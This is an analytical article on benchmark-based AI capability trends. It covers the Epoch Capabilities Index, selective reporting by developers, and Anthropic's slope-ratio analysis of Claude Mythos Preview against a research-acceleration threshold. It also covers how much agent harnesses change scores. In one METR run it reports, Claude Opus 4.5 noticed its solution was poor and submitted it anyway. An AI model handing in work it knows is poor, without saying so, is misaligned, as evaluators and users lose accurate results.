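Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, chose a compromise. They assume that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning or following instructions, determine all the benchmark scores. For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, the level of skill k is

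skill k = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

Each family has its own α for each skill, but all families share the β values, so one model is enough to estimate a new family's α. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret α as a family's efficiency at turning computing resources into skill. α also reflects anything else the family's models share, such as the quality of their data or their later training. A model's log-odds on a benchmark are a weighted sum of its skills plus a constant. The researchers fitted the law to 30 families of open models and 12 benchmarks.

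Cai and colleagues kept this structure but treated the family values as random draws from a normal distribution, so the fit estimates how much families vary and how their skills correlate. They gave each skill at least one *anchor benchmark*, which they assumed measures only that skill. Without anchors, infinitely many different mixtures of the skills would predict the same scores. They also set a minimum expected score to account for random guessing, which the Epoch Capabilities Index formula lacks.

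The proof that the estimates approach the true values assumes that the number of families grows while the number of models in each stays fixed, so adding more models from the same few families would not meet that assumption.

A trend line with a separate intercept for each developer has the same structure, but uses release date instead of size and training data. However, a shared slope is easier to defend for the effect of model size than for progress over time, because developers can speed up or fall behind.

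### How missing scores can look like progress

Suppose a family's log-odds are 0.8 higher on agentic benchmarks than on all others and, for simplicity, that every benchmark has the same difficulty and a slope of 1. If the family's models score 50% on the other benchmarks, they score 69% on agentic ones.

An evaluator has four scores for one of these models, and one of them is agentic. The average is 54.8%, or 0.19 in log-odds, so the advantage raises the least-squares estimate by about 0.2. A year later the developer releases a model that is no better, but three of its four available scores are agentic. The average is now 64.3%, and the estimate is about 0.6 too high. The chart therefore shows a false gain of 0.4 for the family over that year.

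Agentic skill arguably deserves to count, which would put the correct figure somewhere above zero. If the target is an even mix of agentic and ordinary benchmarks, the first model's estimate is about 0.2 too low and the later one's is about 0.2 too high, so the false gain is still 0.4.

The effect of a 0.4 difference in log-odds on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the benchmarks' slopes. It is about 2 points with four benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI and 5 points with four as shallow as WeirdML. At 14 points a year, those effects equal about seven weeks and four months of frontier progress.

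Missing scores do less harm if they are missing at random. For a model with four scores drawn at random from a large pool that is half agentic, the advantage would add 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which would fall to 0.1 with sixteen scores. This variation makes each point noisier but doesn't bias the slope of the trend line. The slope is biased when the share of agentic scores changes with the release date, which could easily happen as developers start to advertise their models as agents.

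Very hard benchmarks distort a least-squares estimate less. The same advantage of 0.8 raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 2% only to about 4%.

### What developers choose to report

There is good evidence that developers report different benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that the announcements of 139 models, released by 11 developers in 2025, highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, including GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, were widely used. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks serve more to tell a story of progress than to compare models.

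These figures cover press releases and blog posts but not model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release, so developers may have published more results in common than the figures suggest. One year of data is also too little to tell whether developers' choices were changing.

A benchmark that only one developer uses is less of a danger to a combined index than selective reporting on shared benchmarks, where a developer publishes its good results and leaves out the bad ones. If only Claude models took a test and all of them had the same advantage on it, the test would come out as easier and their capability estimates would not change. The test could still help compare Claude models with each other, but it couldn't link them to other model families.

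Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that relying on developers' reports alone could bias the index, so the institute also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This helps, but of the five benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list as Epoch AI's internal evaluations, three were in mathematics, one was in science and one was in coding. For a Claude model with few other results, that mix would have given a lot of weight to mathematics, one of its weaker subjects.

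A developer could also publish inflated scores. To check for this, Epoch AI took eight models, each from a different developer, and compared their reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own.

| Model | Reported (%) | Epoch AI's test (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
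| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, but the standard errors were so large that a gap had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to be significant. Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 0.7 points, which is well within the noise. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The comparison makes large exaggeration on this benchmark unlikely, but it gives no information about omitted results because it includes only published scores.

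Ho and colleagues tested more broadly whether models do better on benchmarks that developers optimise for. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. Using only benchmarks created since 2024, they estimated capabilities separately from the optimized-for benchmarks and from the rest. The optimized-for benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier, which rises by 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37. Because the result is an average over all models, one family could still benefit much more than another. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would make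 their models look closer to proprietary models in capability than they are.

The slope of the frontier also changed little when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, which suggests that it does not depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Over 100 random selections, the median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. But this test did not imitate selective reporting, because it removed each dropped benchmark for every model, whereas selective reporting removes particular scores from particular models.

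### A ranking that reversed

In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict the time horizons METR would publish for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. He added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, refitted the index on ten agentic or difficult reasoning benchmarks, and converted the resulting capability scores into time horizons using eight models that METR had already measured.

Of the two new models, GPT-5.3 Codex had only three scores (Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro and Cybench) and Claude Opus 4.6 had only four (Terminal-Bench 2.0, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and a version of SWE-bench Verified). GPT-5.3 Codex was slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only benchmark they shared, with 65% against 63%. Yet the fitted time horizon was much longer for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because of its extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest of the ten benchmarks by the fit's estimate.

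The forecaster did not believe the result. He suspected both companies had published the scores that suited them, and guessed that the two models were closer together, at roughly 8 to 9 hours each.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results, including a very high score on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added them, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had no new scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost much of the credit for its best result, and GPT-5.3 Codex gained credit for its score on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex now ranked slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led both with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

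Gemini 3.1 Pro played the same role as Middle in the invented example, because its results changed the estimated difficulty of benchmarks that the other two models did not share. The published index is less fragile. GPT-5.3 Codex would not have qualified for it with only three scores, and Epoch AI says that new results may shift existing values slightly. But a newly released model usually has the fewest scores, and its point on a trend chart can strongly affect the trend line.

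## What a trend fitted to one developer's models shows

If every model on a chart comes from one developer, a changing mix of developers can't distort the trend. Anthropic has published the best-documented such trend. In April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, introduced a measure of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The measure helps Anthropic judge whether AI has sped up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, which is a threshold in its safety policy. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, and by one calculation progress had become more than four times as fast.

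### Anthropic's index and slope ratio

The *Anthropic ECI* (AECI) is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with public ECI values. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores but can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

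The index treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry. For the trend, Anthropic keeps only each model's highest-scoring setting and drops any model that did not set a new company record. This leaves few data points and favours scores that are high by chance, especially for models that Anthropic tested at many settings.

Anthropic then splits the series at a chosen model, the *breakpoint*, and fits one straight line to the earlier part and another to the later part. The *slope ratio* is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means no change of pace. Anthropic tried the three models before Mythos Preview as breakpoints and reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A web page titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the slopes from the legend of Anthropic's chart:

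| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |

The choice of breakpoint affects the later slope but hardly changes the earlier one. Anthropic's threshold corresponds to a doubling of the pace, and these ratios fall below, on and far above it.

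### Why the breakpoint matters so much

A forum comment quotes a passage from the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later in April. According to that passage, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it.

Suppose the model at the breakpoint is exactly on the line and the next record-setter is 5.8 points above it. The later slope then depends on how much time separates the two:

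| Time since breakpoint | Rise expected from the trend | Actual rise | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 13.6 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

In general, if b is the earlier slope, e is the new model's height above the line and L is the time since the breakpoint in years,

slope ratio = 1 + e / (b × L)

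The same jump therefore looks like a near-quadrupling of the pace or a modest increase, depending on where the analyst splits the series. Anthropic's actual ratios do not fall steadily as the breakpoint moves earlier, because real models sit somewhat above or below the trend line.

A recent breakpoint also magnifies errors. If Mythos Preview's score were 2 points too high, the ratio in this illustration would be too high by about 0.9 with a two-month gap and by 0.15 with a one-year gap. Anthropic acknowledges that the score is quite uncertain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure such a capable model precisely.

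Anthropic tested whether the ratio was stable by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. The second check is useful because the newest point always has high leverage on the fit, but the card gives no figures for either check.

### What Anthropic thinks caused the rise

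Anthropic accepts that its models' capability trend steepened before Mythos Preview, but denies that AI had doubled the pace of its research. In interviews, staff who worked on the advances Anthropic could identify said AI had not helped significantly. Anthropic also argues that the slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any AI that sped up that work would have been an earlier model.

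Technical staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic calculates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two. Doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. When Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were smaller than staff had first thought, or different.

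The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic concedes that they are also the hardest to substantiate publicly. The productivity argument depends on self-reports and on an estimate of how much extra research labour adds to progress. Even if Anthropic is right about the cause, a forecaster still needs to know whether the faster pace would last, and Anthropic said in April that it did not know.

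### What happened after Mythos Preview

Later Claude models provide a better test than any choice of breakpoint. They should have moved further and further above the old line if Anthropic had entered a period of faster progress, but stayed about the same distance above it if Mythos Preview was a single step up.

Anthropic confirmed in its card for Claude Opus 5 that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the old trend. They were less capable than Mythos Preview and set no record, so they did not affect the slope ratio.

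Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, set a record in June 2026. Anthropic gave it an AECI of 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

Mythos 5's score was strong evidence against a fourfold acceleration but weak evidence against a twofold one. Nine weeks separated the two models. Starting from 158.91, the old slope of 13.6 points a year predicts 161.3 for Mythos 5, almost exactly what Anthropic measured. The steepest April slope, 67.4 points a year, predicts 170.5, far outside the 95% interval for Mythos 5 (157.32 to 165.39). But 28.8 points a year, nearly double the earlier pace, predicts 163.9, which is inside that interval.

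Those intervals are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, that procedure produces half the spread that choosing a fresh set of benchmarks would. The AECI isn't a simple average, but its intervals may have a similar problem. But the models share many benchmarks, so the gap between two models' scores may be more certain than either score.

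Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 162.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, added another model and refitted the whole index:

| Model | Release (2026) | AECI in its own card | AECI after September refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.29 | 159.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 160.73 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 161.98 | 161.98 |

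On the refitted index, the score rises 2.5 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in twelve weeks, or about 11 points a year. The refit lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, which is well within its error bars but not much less than that gain. A reader who copied each model's score from its own card would see almost no progress between June and September, so a trend should use scores from a single fit.

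From this evidence, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably shifted the whole trend line upward once, without permanently speeding up progress. This conclusion fits the scores well, but the September series contains only a few models after the jump.

A one-off jump could explain METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. If models came out evenly over the following year and scores jumped 5.8 points in April, halfway through, the jump alone would add about 8.7 points a year to the slope of a line fitted to that year. Added to a trend of 13.6 points a year, that would make the line about 1.6 times as steep, which is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A one-off jump and a lasting speedup of this size are hard to tell apart until more models come out.

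With so few models, the trend also depends on which ones are counted. In July, Opus 5 nominally had the highest AECI yet, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model and left the slope ratio unchanged because the model's score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. In September, Anthropic described Opus 5 as its previous frontier.

### Explanations other than faster progress

Anthropic treats Mythos and Opus as separate classes of model, and the Mythos models are widely thought to be larger. Opus 4.7 falls on the trend line, and the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview's lead came from its larger size. If so, the chart has the same problem as one that a stronger developer enters late.

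Results in cybersecurity fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but was much worse at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic counted a full working exploit in 8.8% of Opus 4.8's attempts and 70.8% of Mythos Preview's. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, where Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

Anthropic calls Opus 5 the first Opus-class model to score above the trend. By a rough calculation, it was about 5 points above the April line, compared with 1 point for Opus 4.7. If size alone explained the jump, Opus models should have stayed on the old line. Anthropic may have made Opus 5 larger or carried over improvements from the Mythos models, or Opus models may have started to improve faster. Anthropic described the picture as inconclusive.

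Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tuned its models to its internal benchmarks. Developers can see their own benchmarks throughout development, so their models may improve more on those benchmarks than elsewhere. That would look like acceleration only if the effect grew from model to model. There is little direct evidence either way. Anthropic describes the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and says a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

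The choice of test can change which model scores higher. Mythos 5 has a higher AECI than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found that it did somewhat worse on CoBench, a test built from real engineering problems at the company.

Faults in private benchmarks are also hard for outsiders to find. Anthropic discovered that one of its tests, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, had run on different processors at different times. The published speedup grew 2.1-fold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, but it grew 3.1-fold when Anthropic repeated the test with the processor held constant. The fault understated progress, but it could as easily have exaggerated it.

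Outside testing offers some reassurance. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and, in findings Anthropic published, described the results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and relied partly on information from Anthropic. When METR later tested Mythos 5.1, the model did especially well at a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. According to Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that the company had optimised its training for similar tasks.

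The public ECI shows less of a jump. Extending Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.07 in December 2025 gives about 162 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48, so Anthropic's best public model was close to the field's trend. This doesn't rule out faster progress at Anthropic, because a developer that starts behind the leader and catches up must improve faster than the frontier.

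A more relevant comparison uses only Claude scores, which rose about 16 points a year on the public index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5. That is faster than the old trend of 13.6 points a year, but slower than the roughly 18 points a year that the old trend plus a 5.8-point jump would have averaged. This suggests that Claude models exceeded the old trend, though perhaps by less than Anthropic measured. The check is rough because the two indices have different scales.

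### What a second developer's result adds

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were above the earlier trend on its cybersecurity tasks. The tasks were the institute's own, so tuning to Anthropic's private benchmarks could not easily explain Mythos Preview's result. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, so nothing specific to Anthropic, such as the introduction of the Mythos class, could explain that model's result.

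A later Epoch AI analysis, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared recent models with a linear trend that began in early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). By comparison, 5.8 points on the AECI trend is about 5 months of progress.

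GPT-5.5's results therefore confirm that models from more than one developer were ahead of schedule, but not that OpenAI had made as large a jump as Anthropic. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. An analyst who used the early version would have concluded that the two companies had advanced by about the same amount.

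Epoch AI's index includes four of the institute's sets of hacking challenges and two of its simulated computer networks, so it doesn't independently confirm the institute's finding. Those networks were among the main sources of Mythos Preview's lead, as was SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic created.

Testing two developers' models on the same tasks does not rule out causes that affect both, such as a higher token limit or a better harness for the newest models. The suite might also contain many tasks that became solvable at about the same level of ability, so that a small general improvement produced a large rise in the score. Adding more developers would not remove either problem.

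Epoch AI took some precautions against changes in test conditions. It used only those runs on the institute's simulated networks that had a budget of 100 million tokens. It made an exception for GPT-4o, whose performance had levelled off well before its smaller limit. OpenAI had changed the set-up of its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI entered the results as two separate benchmarks.

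Finally, the result concerns cybersecurity, and much of Epoch AI's evidence is about one part of it, developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic may both have improved at that without a similar acceleration elsewhere. Confirming a general acceleration would require another developer's models to rise above trend on a broad set of tasks, preferably with older models rerun under the same conditions.

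### When one developer is enough

A single-developer series is the right choice for measuring that developer's own rate of progress. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of its own research, so adding OpenAI's models would only make that pace harder to measure. The analyst should still score all the models in a single fit, show different model classes separately, and report the slope with and without the newest model. It also helps to compare the forecasts from a one-time step and a change of slope, because they differ greatly. After two years, a one-time step of 5.8 points would still add only 5.8 points, while a doubled slope would add 27.

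A trend fitted to one developer's models can't measure the field's rate of progress. If the field's average gave equal weight to five developers, a 5.8-point jump by one of them would raise it by only about 1.2 points. The frontier would rise only by the amount that developer's new score exceeded the previous best.

More Claude models would make the estimate of Anthropic's rate more precise but would not show how much rates differ between developers. Adding a second developer would give only a first indication of this, because with two developers the usual 95% interval for the field's rate would extend 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

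## How much a score changes with the harness

Adding more developers to a chart does not control for differences between harnesses. Researchers who ran the same model in two or more harnesses have reported score differences from zero to more than 30 points. One of the largest differences involved a harness that did not keep the model's earlier reasoning, while the smallest came from comparisons between well-developed harnesses.

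### Where the harness acts during a run

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The harness first combines a description of the task, general instructions and a list of tools into the *context*, which is the text the model reads. The model replies, and the harness checks whether the reply is a tool call, a final answer or a malformed message. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and prompts the model again. This continues until the model submits a final answer or the run reaches a limit.

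Each of these steps can favour one model family. The instructions are probably the easiest part to tailor. Anthropic and OpenAI optimised their coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, as METR notes in a February 2026 comparison. Both harnesses have elaborate prompts that instruct the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Keeping a list doesn't always help. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, noticed only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

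Scores also depend on which tools the harness provides. A model trained with a particular file-editing tool will probably use it better than a model that wasn't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which adding one search tool raised several models' scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points. They also cite a case in which an agent did better with fewer tools. After the software company Vercel cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

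Harnesses also differ in how they parse replies. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations that comes with four harnesses. One ends the run if the model makes a formatting error in a tool call, while another tolerates the same error. The stricter harness also ignores all but the first of several tool calls made at once. That rule would hurt a model family that often makes several calls at once more than one that makes them one at a time.

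Requests to a model can time out or hit a usage limit for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, and the harness may retry them or record a failure. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared open models across several hosting companies and found that the hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model, GLM-4.6, than established ones. A harness that makes few retries would therefore lower the newest models' scores on a chart more than the others.

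At the other extreme, a harness can do so much that the model hardly matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe this in their benchmark, ComtradeBench, where the agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. On one task, seven models submitted identical files. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and checked the records against the correct ones, average scores on that task ranged from 0 to 1. A trend measured in the original harness would have been almost flat however much the models improved.

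On long tasks the context fills up, and the harness has to drop or summarise old material. It may also discard the private reasoning that the model produced at earlier steps. Discarding this reasoning will lower scores more for model families trained to rely on it.

Finally, a run needs a token budget and a stopping rule. A tight budget penalises models that use many tokens. METR saw GPT-5 end many Codex runs with a short report and an offer of further help, though there was no user to reply. A harness that ends the run at any message without a tool call would cut off a model that pauses like this partway through a task.

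### The same model in different harnesses

The 9.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's SWE-bench Pro scores in the standardised SEAL harness and in Claude Code is large compared with the gaps between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in SEAL. The published scores have no error bars. The public version of the benchmark has 731 tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If both runs used all of them, a rough calculation gives the difference a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A different reasoning setting or token budget could still account for part of it.

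Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues read these figures as percentage points. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important part of a benchmark's set-up and says it affects weaker models more. The prompt mattered much less on GPQA Diamond, which involves no tools. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) with one open model, its average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions those differences were not significant.

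A harness poorly suited to the task can lower scores far more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compared a software engineering harness with a general-purpose one on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the software engineering harness and 34% with the general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both scores dropped by 34 points, so the gap between the models stayed the same. On a chart that mixed the two harnesses, however, either model could appear to be ahead.

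Pass rates were much closer in a comparison of three open-source coding harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for the ICML 2026 conference, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, pass rates in any two harnesses differed by between 0 and 8 points, or at most four tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero for every pair except the one with the largest gap.

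Token use varied far more than pass rates, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. The small gaps in pass rate may therefore depend on a generous token limit. Under a low limit, the harness that uses the most tokens would lose many of its successes. Vats and Golev also found that each harness had its own pattern of failures with both models. For example, OpenHands-SDK runs often failed at checking the work or reached the limit on turns, while OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out.

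The τ-bench results seem to show a larger effect, but the sample is very small. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in all four harnesses, on the same 15 retail tasks and with one attempt at each. The average rewards were:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
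| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The largest difference is 0.267 for GPT-4o, or four tasks out of 15. None of the three models' scores differed significantly between its best and worst harness. When the researchers reran one combination unchanged, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. If repeated runs usually differ by that much, four harnesses of equal quality would produce an average gap of about 0.24 between the best and worst scores, which is close to the gaps in the table.

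Still, ReAct came last for all three models, which is some evidence of a real effect. If the harnesses were equally good, the chance of the same one finishing last each time would be about 1 in 16. But these figures are not a sound basis for correcting a trend.

A larger experiment suggests that the effect depends on the model family. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a plan in advance and tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness was ReAct, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before carrying it out. Each model had three attempts at each question in each harness, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished.

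On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. This excludes attempts affected by a software fault that occurred mainly in the two planning harnesses. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The true effect is uncertain because excluding them could also bias the result if the fault was more common on difficult questions. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the same questions. Even that may overstate the effect, since noise alone would separate the best and worst of three scores by about 1.7 standard deviations on average.

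The planner-actor-rater design beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an evaluator adopted that harness for every model, a chart could show Anthropic catching up even if no model had changed. However, ReAct had a web browser while the other two harnesses had a search tool, so the tools may explain the result, rather than how the harness divides the work. Starace also ran the models with reasoning turned off, and the pattern could differ with it on.

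### ARC-AGI-3 with and without the model's earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tests models in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model writes its own notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

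In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, the same model has very different scores in the two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score is 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, a difference of 37 points. At low effort, the difference is 80 points. Changing the reasoning setting greatly affects the score in the Standard harness but barely affects it in the Provider Adapter. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

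ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so small differences in the table mean little, and the oddly higher score with no effort than with low effort may be partly chance. The gap between the columns is far too consistent to be chance. Higher spending doesn't explain the better result either, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. On the games that the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

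OpenAI had already complained about the official Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support the claim that the harness mattered.

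News coverage often mistakenly compared scores across the two harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the model's score as 99.9%, and many outlets, including TNW in its launch coverage, compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

In the Standard harness, the score rose 54.9 points, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Plotting Astra's 99.9% from a different harness instead would give a rise of 92.1 points, and 40% of that apparent gain would come from the change of harness. A line between the two models would be 1.7 times as steep, whatever their release dates. In log-odds it would be about 3.1 times as steep, because 99.9% is so close to 100%.

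The mistake would also make a later model that scored 80% in the Standard harness look like a step backwards from 99.9%. That model would actually be 17 points better than GPT-6 Astra in the same harness.

Comparing only scores from developer-designed settings gives a smaller rise than mixing the two kinds of settings: 61.6 points, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from OpenAI's own software and the public games, while GPT-6 Astra's comes from ARC Prize's software and a mostly secret set. The 100% limit may also hide some of GPT-6 Astra's advantage.

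The harness may matter more for the newer model. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25 points higher under Provider Adapter than under Standard, and GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher, though the same caveat about the different games and software applies. If the effect does differ between models, subtracting the same number of points from every Provider Adapter score would not recover the Standard trend.

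### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR found no comparable effect in its test. It runs most of its time-horizon measurements in two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one.

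Critics suspected that these harnesses understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own products. To test this, a METR researcher measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with METR's existing results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. All four measurements used METR's newer task suite.

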